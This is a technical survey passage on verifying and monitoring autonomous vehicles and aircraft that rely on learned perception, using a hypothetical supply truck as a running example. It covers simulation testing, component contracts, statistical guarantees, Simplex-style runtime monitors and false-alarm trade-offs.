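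Dreossi and colleagues applied the method to braking systems with several image-recognition networks, including one in Udacity's self-driving simulator. They note that such a search can find failures but cannot prove that a system is correct. If two classifiers have the same error rate, the one that errs mostly inside the region of uncertainty will cause more collisions.

The two imaginary classifiers would not be enough for the truck. Whether the classifier always output "person" or always output "unknown", the tracker would receive a constant label. It would therefore keep the person's history, and the predictor could detect that the person was walking. The dusk crossing would look safe at both extremes and fall outside the region of uncertainty. To find this case, the integrator would need a third imaginary classifier that keeps switching between labels.

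Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026) extend the search to several vehicles in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*. They note that testers usually fix the surrounding traffic and test one self-driving car. Their method, EVITA, looks for scenes in which several self-driving vehicles interact in varied ways, while keeping each scene as simple as possible. It would suit the two supply trucks that meet on a narrow road, but engineers would still have to trace any conflict it found to a component in one of the trucks.

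The update experiments described earlier test more directly whether component scores predict such failures. A better component score sometimes went with worse results for the system, although a large drop in the score could still give a useful warning. Zheng and colleagues argue that, like accuracy, varied test inputs and tests that activate more of a network's internal units provide limited evidence about the safety of the whole system.

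### Simulation and physical tests

Most of these methods need simulation, because testers can't safely put people in front of a truck 10,000 times. Simulation also lets the integrator repeat the same scene with one component changed, which the step-by-step procedure requires. According to the Department of Defense, fast simulation can cover trillions of scenarios. A thousand computers running at ten times normal speed could simulate the 30 million hours needed for the truck's collision target in about four months. But some decision software runs only in real time, which would extend the work to more than three years.

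Those simulated hours would support a claim about real collisions only if the simulator reproduced the errors that the components make on the road. Simulated images may lack the blur, glare and clutter of real ones, which engineers call the reality gap. A simulator may also ignore processing delays, so the guidebook recommends running the software on the same type of computer that the vehicle uses, to check that decisions arrive in time. An integrator that lacks the supplier's software or interface documents has to guess how the sealed component behaves in order to simulate it.

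The results of simulating the Tempe crash depend heavily on the assumptions. Volvo tested its own emergency braking against 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally and that she walked in a straight line at constant speed. The British firm Thatcham Research then tested a real car of the same model on a closed course, with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably, which supports the simulated result.

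Uber ran data from the crash through its September 2018 software. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. By then, Uber had changed the tracking rule, the pedestrian forecasts and the emergency response, and NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* adds that the software contained other changes. Because this version labelled her correctly, the simulation could not show whether keeping her tracking history would alone have prevented the crash. To test that, Uber would have had to combine the old classifier with the new tracking rule, as in the truck's step-by-step test.

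The Department of Defense recommends alternating between large batches of cheap simulations and a few accurate physical tests. The simulations show where the system begins to fail, and testers choose physical tests near that boundary because tests with predictable results add little information. If the simulated and physical results differ, the simulator is usually wrong, and testers have to correct it and run the batch again. They should compare the spread of the two sets of results as well as their averages.

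For the truck, the integrator could stage 200 dusk crossings on a test track and count how often the classifier changes its label. If the labels change less often in the simulator, the simulator probably undercounts wrong forecasts. The integrator could then insert label changes into the simulated classifier's output at the rate measured on the test track. The timing of the changes also matters, because two changes in quick succession leave a shorter tracking history than two that are seconds apart.

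## Contracts between components and proofs built on them

A proof can cover every scene that meets its assumptions, including scenes that nobody thought to simulate, while joint tests cover only the scenes that the integrator runs. No one can yet prove much about eight learned components at once, so engineers try to prove something about each component and then combine the results. They use contracts, which state what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold.

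### A detector and a planner

This example uses invented figures and, for simplicity, treats everything in the truck that locates people as one detector. The detector's contract is that it reports each person's position to within 0.5 m in daylight. The planner's contract is that the truck stops at least 2 m short of anyone standing in its path if position errors are at most 0.5 m. The truck needs 30 m to stop from 15 m/s, so the planner starts braking when the reported distance falls to 32.5 m. The true distance is then at least 32 m, which leaves at least 2 m after the truck stops.

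The two contracts join as follows:

- If the position error is at most 0.5 m, the planner keeps a 2 m gap.
- In daylight, the detector's position error is at most 0.5 m.
- Therefore, in daylight, the detector and planner together keep a 2 m gap.

Computer scientists call this assume-guarantee reasoning. It works because the detector guarantees at least as much as the planner assumes. An engineer can prove that the planner meets its contract knowing only what the detector guarantees, which is useful when a truck's parts come from several firms. Supplier A could commit to a contract without disclosing its training data, although the integrator would still need evidence that the component meets the contract.

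At dusk, the detector's contract no longer applies. Suppose its error grows to 3 m. The planner still brakes when the detector reports a person 32.5 m away, but the person may be only 29.5 m away, which is too close for the truck to stop in time. Neither component has broken its contract. The integrator could write another contract for dusk that allows errors of up to 3 m, and have the planner brake at a reported 35 m. It could also restrict the truck to daylight, but then the proof would depend on the operating-domain detector, another learned component, to recognise dusk.

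A contract about tracks would cover the changing labels, but one about position would not, because the reported positions could be accurate throughout. The motion predictor assumes that a track goes back to when the person first came into view, while the tracker guarantees this only as long as the label stays the same. The guarantee is weaker than the assumption, so an engineer who wrote both down would find the problem before running any simulation.

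### What compositional certification would need

If contracts could support a whole safety case, an authority could approve a component once and accept that approval in every vehicle that used it. *Compositional Certification*, a set of slides by Rushby from the research institute SRI International, lists what this would take. Each component's properties must be precise enough to check at its interface, and the properties must combine into one that engineers can evaluate for the whole system. Components must also be unable to affect each other except through known interfaces, even when one is faulty or hostile.

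That last condition is hard to meet. Components often share a computer, so if the classifier takes too much processor time, the tracker's output may arrive late. Aircraft builders prevent this with partitioning, which gives each program its own memory and time slots. Rushby argues that partitioning makes this kind of reasoning safe, because a property that holds for a component alone still holds after installation. But partitioning would not have helped with the truck's changing labels or tighter boxes, which reached the next component through the proper interface.

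Components also interact through the machine they control. When the truck brakes hard, its nose dips, the camera tilts and the reported positions shift. The detector's guarantee may therefore hold only if the planner brakes gently, which the planner can do only if it receives accurate positions. A proof can still use both guarantees if they hold at the start and each depends only on what the other component did earlier. But someone must first notice that braking tilts the camera. Rushby's example of missing such an interaction is the loss of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose builders had reused software designed for Ariane 4's different flight path.

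Rushby explains that these interactions are why the Federal Aviation Administration certifies only complete aeroplanes, engines and propellers. It has limited procedures for reusing software and for granting approval in stages, but the first approval always covers the whole system, and the agency reserves the right to look inside every component.

In the doctoral thesis *A Harmonized Compositional Assurance Approach for Safety-Critical Systems*, Ruiz López proposes giving reused components partial credit through contracts that state their assumptions and guarantees in structured language. The thesis describes identifying the assumptions as very laborious. This is even harder for a learned component, because some of its assumptions may have come from the training data. The truck's predictor, for example, had an undocumented assumption that distances were about 10 per cent too short.

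### Why learned components strain the method

Nobody can prove that a detector finds pedestrians, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels. Verification tools can prove narrower properties, such as that small changes to the pixels of one image will not change its label. Bensalem and colleagues point out that these tools can handle only a limited number of artificial neurons or varying inputs. They conclude that existing methods cannot give provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned components, and propose establishing statistical guarantees for the components and using them to derive guarantees for the system. Researchers have proved the safety of complete control loops whose sensors supply only a few numbers. The truck's planner, which receives positions and speeds, would therefore be a more realistic target for proof than its camera detector.

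Meaning can also be lost between components. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a planner that reasons about a scene description from which a pedestrian is missing. Even if its reasoning is correct for that description, its conclusion can be wrong for the actual road.

The truck's tracker can misjudge distance because the formula it uses to convert box height to distance assumes a person 1.7 m tall. A child 1.2 m tall who stands 34 m away should get a box about 71 pixels high, from which the tracker computes a distance of 48 m. The child is 14 m closer than the truck calculates, even though the detector drew the box perfectly and the tracker applied its formula correctly. A contract that covered only the accuracy of the box would not reveal this error.

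### Statistical guarantees over a long drive

A learned component usually meets its contract only with some probability. Suppose each of five components meets its contract with probability 0.99 during one encounter. The probability that at least one fails is at most 5 × 0.01 = 0.05, so all five contracts hold with probability at least 0.95, even if the failures are not independent.

The period a guarantee covers matters more. If the detector's guarantee holds with probability 0.99 for each image, and the camera takes ten images per second, the sum of the failure probabilities reaches 100 × 0.01 = 1 after ten seconds. From then on, the integrator can't rule out that the detector is certain to break its guarantee at least once. For the guarantee to hold with probability 0.95 over an eight-hour day, or 288,000 images, it could fail on at most about one image in 5.8 million. Supporting that claim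 would take about 17 million independent test images without a failure.

However, a single bad position estimate seldom causes a collision, so a contract that applies to each image may be stricter than the planner needs. The integrator could instead write the contract for a sequence of images, as Pai did for "No Entry" signs by requiring detections in six of 12 images.

### Proofs about a taxiing aircraft

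Researchers have tried several of these ideas on TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. TaxiNet has 24 layers and receives colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. It estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading angle from each image. A conventional controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the centreline and must not turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

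Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, split this system into two parts. One contains the controller and a model of the aircraft's movement, and the other contains the camera and network. They first confirmed that the aircraft stays safe if the network is always right. A program then worked backwards from the unsafe states to find the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on the network's outputs that still guarantees safety.

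This condition can be easier to meet than accuracy. In the simplest version, the researchers sorted positions and headings into three classes each, which gives nine possible outputs. An aircraft that is right of the centreline and pointing further right has to turn left. Three of the nine outputs make the controller turn it left, and two of those three are wrong but harmless.

In that version, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states, and the assumption had seven. With 101 classes of position, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. The computation for this larger version took 82 seconds on a laptop. The proof shows that the modelled aircraft stays safe as long as the network's outputs satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu and colleagues considered it infeasible to prove that the network satisfies the assumption, because nobody can model the network, camera and surroundings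 precisely enough.

They suggest checking the assumption while the aircraft is moving, but they calculated that the probability of a violation approaches 1 as the run gets longer. This check uses only the network's estimates and not the aircraft's true position, which makes the assumption stricter, so a violation does not necessarily mean that the aircraft leaves the taxiway.

Another way to deal with the network is to measure how often it is wrong. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counted its answers for each true position and heading. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network reported this 67.5 per cent of the time. They replaced the camera and network with a table of these frequencies. A program called a probabilistic model checker could then calculate, in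 less than a tenth of a second, the chance that the aircraft would leave the taxiway within 30 steps.

The method works for a network of any size because it uses only the network's outputs. But the frequencies are estimates, and when the researchers tried to calculate confidence intervals for the result, they got no further than four steps in two hours. The method also assumes that the images are independent and representative, and that their distribution does not shift in use.

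Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, found that TaxiNet classified an aircraft's heading correctly in 91.25 per cent of bright images but only 53.87 per cent of dark ones. They built a separate table for each lighting condition and calculated the worst-case probability that the aircraft would break either safety limit during two stretches of 20 steps. They assumed at least a 90 per cent chance that it started on the centreline, pointing straight ahead.

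| Light during the two stretches | Worst-case probability of breaking a limit |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| One table for all images | 0.307 |

The last row shows the figure an integrator would get without separating the images by light. That figure is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and little more than half the figure for one that taxis only in the dark. Watson and colleagues advise against taking the probabilities literally, because their model has only 15 combinations of position and heading, plus an error state. The difference between bright and dark is still a good reason to write separate contracts for the truck in daylight and at dusk.

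They also derived a rule for longer runs. Suppose each stretch leads to an error with probability at most ε, and the aircraft ends it in a condition from which the same limit applies to the next. The probability of an error within k stretches is then at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The researchers proved ε = 0.01 for bright light from suitable starting conditions, and at that value this limit exceeds 0.5 after 69 stretches. For any mixture of bright and dark stretches, they could prove only ε = 0.306, which gives a limit of 0.84 after five stretches. The limit stays useful over any distance only if ε is zero. They achieved ε = 0 in a model of a small race car that uses lidar, but only on straight sections of track.

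### Error bounds that vary with the vehicle's state

*State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error over a whole run, which avoids the problem of guarantees for single images. Waite and colleagues use conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a limit on future errors from past ones. Suppose the integrator records the largest position error in each of 199 runs. If a new run happens under the same conditions, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the 200. The chance that it exceeds the 190th smallest recorded error is therefore at most 10 in 200, or 5 per cent.

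A single error limit has to cover the worst moments of a run, such as when motion blurs the image at high speed. A proof that allows for such large errors everywhere may fail to show that the vehicle is safe. Waite and colleagues therefore divide the vehicle's possible states into regions, for example by position and speed, and calculate a limit for each. With five regions, each limit must hold with probability 0.99 for all five to hold with probability 0.95. More regions allow a closer fit, but each limit must then hold with a higher probability, which takes more data. With 199 runs, the method could support at most ten regions; with 11 regions, it would return an infinite limit.

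The researchers then calculate every state that the vehicle could reach if its errors stay within the limits. If none of those states is unsafe, the vehicle stays safe for the whole run with probability at least 0.95. The proof requires a known controller, known equations of motion, and independent runs recorded with that controller. They tested the method on the mountain car, a standard toy problem in which a car with a weak engine must build up speed to climb a hill. Their limits left significantly fewer reachable states than limits that varied only with time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea by using a genetic algorithm to choose the regions, and reports tighter results than earlier methods in two case studies.

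The method would be much harder to apply to the truck. A new planner would drive the truck differently, so the integrator would have to record new runs even if the detector stayed the same. Waite and colleagues leave that problem to future work. The truck's target is also far stricter than 95 per cent. A limit that fails in at most one encounter in a million needs at least 999,999 recorded encounters, even with only one region.

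### Replacing a component without repeating every proof

Zheng and colleagues propose a research agenda that would make contracts the basis for assuring whole systems. Engineers would have to verify that each component's guarantees satisfy the next component's assumptions and that interfaces preserve units, timing and uncertainty. They would also have to check that every transformation, such as the truck's conversion of box height to distance, keeps the information that later components need.

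In return, the agenda lets engineers update a learned component without verifying the whole system again, provided they can show that the new version meets the same contracts and the same conditions on interfaces and transformations. This follows from assume-guarantee reasoning, but it depends on how complete the contracts are. If the camera detector's contract had required only that boxes be no more than 10 per cent too large, the integrator could have installed version 4.2 without checking the predictor again, and would have missed the 6.8 m error. A contract that recorded the predictor's reliance on boxes 10 per cent too tall would have exposed the change.

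Zheng and colleagues do not test the claim on an updated system, and they list better theories for such updates as future research. They say the central unsolved problem is combining evidence from components into a defensible claim about the system. They advise against merging a proof, a failure rate from tests and a record of road use into a single confidence score, because these differ in strength and rest on different assumptions.

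### Rules for combining safety assertions

Zhao's *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* proposes automating some of this work with the Composable Assurance Framework, which attaches assertions to each data set and model. An assertion records a property and its description, how it was measured, the resulting value, the evidence, and the conditions under which the value applies. A digital fingerprint ties the assertion to one exact version of the file. The framework has rules for updating an assertion when a component changes, combining assertions when components merge, and making one assertion depend on others. Software applies these rules and blocks a release that breaks the safety policy.

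The lowest robustness score among models that vote is not always a conservative score for the group. Zhao suggests using it for a pair, which gives 0.6 for two models that score 0.8 and 0.6. But suppose three models answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and each gets 60 right. Together they make 120 errors. If these fall in pairs on 60 questions, the majority is wrong on all 60, and the vote scores only 0.4. The size of the loss depends on which errors coincide, which can't be determined from the separate scores.

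When 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80 are added to a chatbot's collection of 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95, the framework calculates a weighted average of 0.92. This is the correct share of accurate documents if the collections do not overlap, but users may experience a different accuracy. If half of their questions concerned the new documents, the average accuracy of the documents they relied on would be 0.875.

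Another rule, as Zhao writes it, requires a chatbot asserted to be "truthful" to have accurate data and a search component that finds the right documents. The release policy instead treats these requirements as sufficient and accepts the system as truthful once both checks pass. But a chatbot can find an accurate document and still misreport it.

Zhao does not prove that the combination rules give valid limits for a system. The only evidence is a worked example of a chatbot, which Zhao calls a proof of concept. The example shows how software could keep the records up to date. When a component changes, the software rechecks only the assertions that depend on it. For the truck, this could have prompted a new test of the motion predictor after the detector's update, if someone had recorded that the predictor depended on version 4.1.

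## Runtime monitors and fallback controllers

Proofs about components depend on assumptions that may stop holding once the truck is on the road. A runtime monitor checks the system as it runs and triggers a safe response when it detects that a required condition is violated. The condition can come from a contract, such as the requirement that a track must not restart while the object is still in view. A suitably designed monitor can keep a machine safe even if nobody has verified the software that normally controls it.

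### The Simplex architecture

The best-known such design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha of the University of Illinois pioneered. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. Engineers have proved the slow one correct but can't verify the fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any, and then check whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the output is always correct.

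With a vehicle, there may be no way to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex instead checks where the command would lead. On the truck, each cycle would work like this:

1. The high-performance controller, which here means all eight learned components, proposes a path and speed.
2. The monitor calculates where the truck would be at the next check if it followed the proposal.
3. If the safe controller could still prevent a collision from there, the truck follows the proposal.
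4. Otherwise, the monitor hands control to the safe controller, a simple program that engineers have verified. On the truck, it only brakes.

At 15 metres per second, the truck needs 30 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the truck covers 1.5 metres between checks, so the monitor must switch to the fallback controller when an obstacle in the path is less than 31.5 metres away. Until then, the monitor doesn't restrict the planner.

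The safe controller's abilities therefore limit the learned controller's freedom. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, set this limit in two ways. For a motor-driven pendulum, they calculated a region of states from which the safe controller could always restore balance. For a small rover, whose surroundings are harder to model with equations, they used limits such as maximum speed and distance from obstacles. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, gave the learned controller more freedom by keeping several safe controllers and calculating the recoverable region for the current conditions.

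The monitor also needs a rule for handing control back. Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a machine unstable. One remedy is to use a different threshold for each direction. For example, the truck might brake at 31.5 m but return control to the planner only when the path is clear for 40 m.

### What must be true for the guarantee to hold

The monitor must detect the danger and switch to the safe controller in time, and that controller must be able to reach a safe state. Faults in the learned software must not interfere with either. To prevent such interference, Nesti and colleagues used partitioning to isolate the neural network and the safety functions from each other on one chip.

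The truck's dusk crossing shows how the first condition can fail. Suppose the monitor treats every obstacle as stationary and ignores people beside the road. A person then steps into the truck's path 20 m ahead. The monitor switches at once, but after a half-second delay the truck has only 12.5 m left to brake and hits the person at 10 metres per second.

Instead of trusting the motion predictor, the integrator could have the monitor assume that anyone might walk into the road at 2 metres per second. The truck takes 3.5 seconds to stop, so the monitor would have to treat anyone within 7 m of the path as already in it, and the truck would brake for most people at the roadside. If the truck is travelling at 5 metres per second, it stops in 1.5 seconds, which reduces the distance to 3 m, so in practice it would have to slow down near people.

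A truck can usually reach a safe state by stopping, except on a railway crossing. An aeroplane in flight cannot stop, so its safe controller must keep it flying. The Boeing 777 has a second controller based on the control laws of the older 747, and Sha says the aircraft should stay within the conditions that this simpler controller can handle. But a pilotless aircraft must also land, and it may need a camera to find the runway. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study that task in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* and note that complex vision tasks have no straightforward alternative to neural networks. The fallback may therefore need a learned component too.

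### Why certifiers like the design

If the conditions hold, the safety proof needs to cover only the monitor, the switch and the safe controller, because it holds for any command the learned components produce. Zheng and colleagues describe the purpose as limiting the learned controller's authority rather than trying to make it fully verifiable.

Aviation already gives credit for such arrangements. Sha describes an autopilot certified to Level A, the strictest assurance level, that takes commands from a flight guidance system certified only to Level C. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, explain that an applicant could likewise assure the monitor and fallback to Level A and the complex function to Level C. They list three conditions for a learned function:

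- The learned function must still reach Level C, and the applicant can take credit for the monitor only once in the whole design.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the learned function in all operating conditions.
- No failure of the learned function may cause the monitor to fail.

Isolation could satisfy the last condition, but Fenn and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone can satisfy the first two. There is no agreed way to show that a neural network has reached Level C. So under current rules the certification case still has to cover the learned components to some extent, even if the proof does not.

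### When the monitor needs learned perception

The truck's braking rule is a line of arithmetic, but it needs the distance to the nearest obstacle. If that distance comes from the two learned detectors, the monitor will also miss any person they both miss. The proof then shows only that the truck stops for people the detectors report.

Even brief perception errors can lead to a collision. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes runs in which a car's perception lost track of the vehicle ahead. When the loss lasted more than 0.4 seconds, emergency braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the highway-following runs ended in a collision. The safety controller treated the vehicle as new when it reappeared, much as the truck's tracker does with a person whose label has changed.

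The National Academies committee makes the same point about operating-domain detectors. A car approved only for motorways in good daylight might use satellite positioning to check which road it is on and a camera to check for fog. If a learned model interprets the camera images, its errors can cause the car to misjudge whether it should be driving at all. The committee suggests training such a model on examples of every way of leaving the domain, so that the examples "surround" it, and then choosing a threshold that catches nearly all departures without too many false alarms. As an alternative, Fenn and colleagues describe a monitor with its own sensors for conditions known to degrade the model. The truck could carry an instrument that measures visibility directly, which would work for fog but not for every condition that confuses a detector.

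The committee also wants each learned component to have a novelty detector, which flags inputs unlike those it was trained on. These detectors can miss unfamiliar features because a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If everyone in a classifier's training images was upright, the classifier may not represent posture, and its detector may not flag a person lying in the road.

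Dario and colleagues distinguish three things a monitor can check: whether conditions are inside the operating domain, whether an input resembles the training data, and whether the model is likely to be wrong. Resemblance to the training data is only a rough guide to error, because a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs and fail on familiar ones. At the dusk crossing, the first two checks might detect nothing unusual. The third check could work without its own learned perception, since one existing monitor detects labels that flip and objects that disappear. A few lines of ordinary code could slow the truck whenever an object's label changes twice in a second.

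### Letting the monitor use a learned output

A monitor that uses no learned components tends to be overcautious. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, which finds obstacles from the geometry of lidar points. Perception Simplex's detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. This guarantee also determines the highest speed at which the car can stop in time. But the monitor has no lane information, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

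Synergistic Simplex lets the monitor use a learned lane detector. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, eases off the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores those further away. Whether the monitor may use a learned output depends on how that output relates to the function it is monitoring, here obstacle detection:

- It may use an output that neither feeds obstacle detection nor depends on it.
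- It may not use an output that feeds obstacle detection, because a single fault could then mislead both the detector and the monitor.
- The design also excludes outputs that depend on obstacle detection, because they would create a loop that the analysis does not cover.

If the monitor finds an obstacle that the learned software missed, it can also report the obstacle back to the planner, which can then try again before the monitor brakes.

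The researchers tested the lane link in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and situation. They made the learned driving model fail to react to a stationary obstacle by replaying the commands it had given on an empty road.

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
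| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

No design hit the obstacle near the lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both monitored cars stopped and did not finish the route. In a separate simulator with a planner that could accept the monitor's reports, the car completed 29 of 39 such routes. The researchers have not yet tested both links in a single system.

The proof assumes that obstacles are stationary and sensors work, so it would not cover the person crossing at dusk. It also covers only cases in which lane detection is right. Bansal and colleagues argue that this adds no new requirement, because a car with faulty lane detection is unsafe anyway. Their own formulas show how much the risk can rise when lane and obstacle detection both fail. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error causes a system failure directly, f₂ the probability that an uncorrected obstacle error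 does so, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the monitor. The probability of system failure is

f₁ for Perception Simplex, and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for Synergistic Simplex.

The paper calls the increase marginal, but its size depends on the values. With invented values of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.5, the probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.5.

How often both fail together therefore matters, but the paper's definition of independence does not cover it. Two outputs count as independent if neither feeds into the other, even if they share a source. In the experiment, one neural network produced both the lanes and the obstacles, so a weakness in that network could affect both. On the truck, a monitor of the camera detector could use the free-space map under this rule, although both components may have learned from images without snow. An assessor would need evidence about joint failures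 as well as a diagram of the data flow.

### Switching between networks on a runway

He and Schumann (2023), in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, use a monitor that chooses between learned components before resorting to a fallback. Their work, led from NASA's Ames Research Center, concerns an uncrewed aircraft that follows a runway's centreline. As with TaxiNet, a neural network interprets the camera images and a simple controller steers the aircraft.

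First, a statistical program maps where the system performs well. It runs the aircraft in a flight simulator and fits a model to the results. Each run takes about three minutes, so the program picks the next run where a new result would improve the model most. It can vary the conditions and swap one network for another.

He and Schumann compared two networks. Tested alone, the first was good overall with a small bias on one side of the centreline, while the second had large errors on the other side. Both steered the aircraft satisfactorily because the controller tolerated the errors. But when they simulated dirt on the camera lens, the first network was still more accurate on average but failed if the dirt was in certain parts of the image, while the second was less sensitive to dirt.

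The monitor uses this map as a set of switching rules. If it detects dirt where the first network fails, it activates the second. If neither network is suitable, it switches to a conventional fallback, following the aviation industry's runtime assurance standard, ASTM F3269. Another example rule prevents rapid switching by activating a network only if the image has been blurred for at least 10 seconds and that network has been inactive for 20 seconds.

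Such a delay is reasonable for dirt or fading light, but the truck would travel 150 m in ten seconds, so it would need a separate, faster rule for pedestrians. The work also relies entirely on simulation. The monitor's code may be simple enough to verify, but the reliability of its thresholds depends on the quality of the simulated runs used to set them.

### Uncertainty as a trigger

A monitor can also act on a component's own estimate of its uncertainty. To calibrate a classifier, engineers run it on labelled images not used for training, group its predictions by assigned probability, and count how many in each group are correct. If only 80 per cent of the predictions assigned a probability of 0.9 are correct, they adjust 0.9 down to 0.8. The National Academies committee says this takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely resemble the component's inputs in use.

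An average can hide the cases that matter. Suppose the truck's classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to many labels, nine-tenths of them in daylight and the rest at dusk. If 95 per cent of the daylight labels and 45 per cent of the dusk labels are right, the total is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9. The classifier is perfectly calibrated overall, yet most of these labels are wrong at dusk. (These figures are invented.)

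*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) computes a score from a model's uncertainty and measured conditions such as fog, light and speed. The example is an object detector for automated valet parking. Experts supply the initial probabilities that link each condition to safe operation, and engineers can refine them with operating data. The work is a proof of concept, so it does not show how many failures the score would catch.

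*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) provides better evidence on timing. The researchers measured uncertainty in two ways while a neural network steered a simulated car. One used an ensemble, which is several networks trained from different random starting points, and took the spread of their answers as a sign of uncertainty. The other used dropout, which runs one network many times with randomly chosen parts switched off each time. They recorded the uncertainty scores during normal driving and set the alarm threshold to give a chosen rate of false alarms. They then looked for alarms before 265 failures in which the car left the road.

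The table gives the percentage of failures that an ensemble of 50 networks predicted.

| Cause of failure | 1 second before | 2 seconds before | 3 seconds before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather or darkness | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Milder rain, fog or snow | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Faults in the driving model | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Grewal and colleagues tested a single network that turned images into steering commands. The warnings were least reliable in mild weather, when the images differed less from the training data. Dropout was less accurate, and fewer than two in five of its alarms were correct. Earlier work had found that three seconds was enough to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 mph. The truck takes 3.5 seconds to stop, so a one-second warning would be of little use. Grewal and colleagues left systems with several modules for future work.

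An uncertainty trigger also can't catch errors made with high confidence. Networks trained on the same data may all give the same wrong answer, and the ensemble then shows little spread. Fenn and colleagues raise this objection to designs that replace an uncertain value with a cautious one, such as assuming the road is slippery when the grip estimate is uncertain.

A monitor that uses a model's internals can perform worse than one that doesn't. *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a monitor that used a planner's internal state to predict when the planned path would be off by more than 2 m on average. It scored 0.868, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A simpler monitor that used only the car's motion, the driving command and the planned path scored 0.924. An integrator could use the simpler kind even without access to a component's internals.

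### False alarms and warning time

If each of the truck's eight components has a monitor, and each monitor gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of hours, the share of hours with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99⁸ ≈ 7.7 per cent,

assuming the alarms are independent. In a fleet of 100 trucks, about eight would stop for no reason in any given hour. The figure would be 8 per cent if no two alarms ever fell in the same hour, and 1 per cent if all eight always did. To keep the whole truck at 1 per cent with independent alarms, each monitor could give a false alarm in only about one hour in 800. False stops can also be dangerous, for example if another vehicle is following closely.

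*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a learned safety condition and has a proven limit on the probability of any false alarm during a whole run. Adding the limits for eight such monitors would give a limit for the whole truck. But requiring more evidence before an alarm delays the detection of real problems.

Field results suggest that 1 per cent of hours is an ambitious target. Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, trained an alarm for an off-road robot on recordings in which a person had taken over to prevent an accident. Annotators marked the moment when continuing became unsafe, usually some time before the person intervened. The alarm adds up signs of danger over successive images, so one odd image does not trigger it. Its threshold is set from a short normal drive at each site. At five new sites, it caught 85 of 142 hazards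 between the marked moment and the intervention, missing 40 per cent, while the best of nine other methods caught 26. Both methods were set to allow ten false alarms an hour, roughly a thousand times the rate assumed for each of the truck's monitors.

Earlier warnings usually come with more false alarms. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) reports on systems that use sound to detect vehicles hidden from view. One detected every vehicle, on average 2.29 seconds before it came into sight, but gave 350 false alarms per hour of hazard-free recording. Another gave 107 per hour but detected only 88 per cent of the vehicles, with an average warning of 1.69 seconds. The false-alarm rates are rough because the recordings contained only about six minutes without a hazard.

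Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose reporting three quantities for every monitor: the harm it prevents, the hazard that remains, and the useful operation lost when it intervenes. The third is needed because a monitor that never let a truck operate would do very well on the first two.

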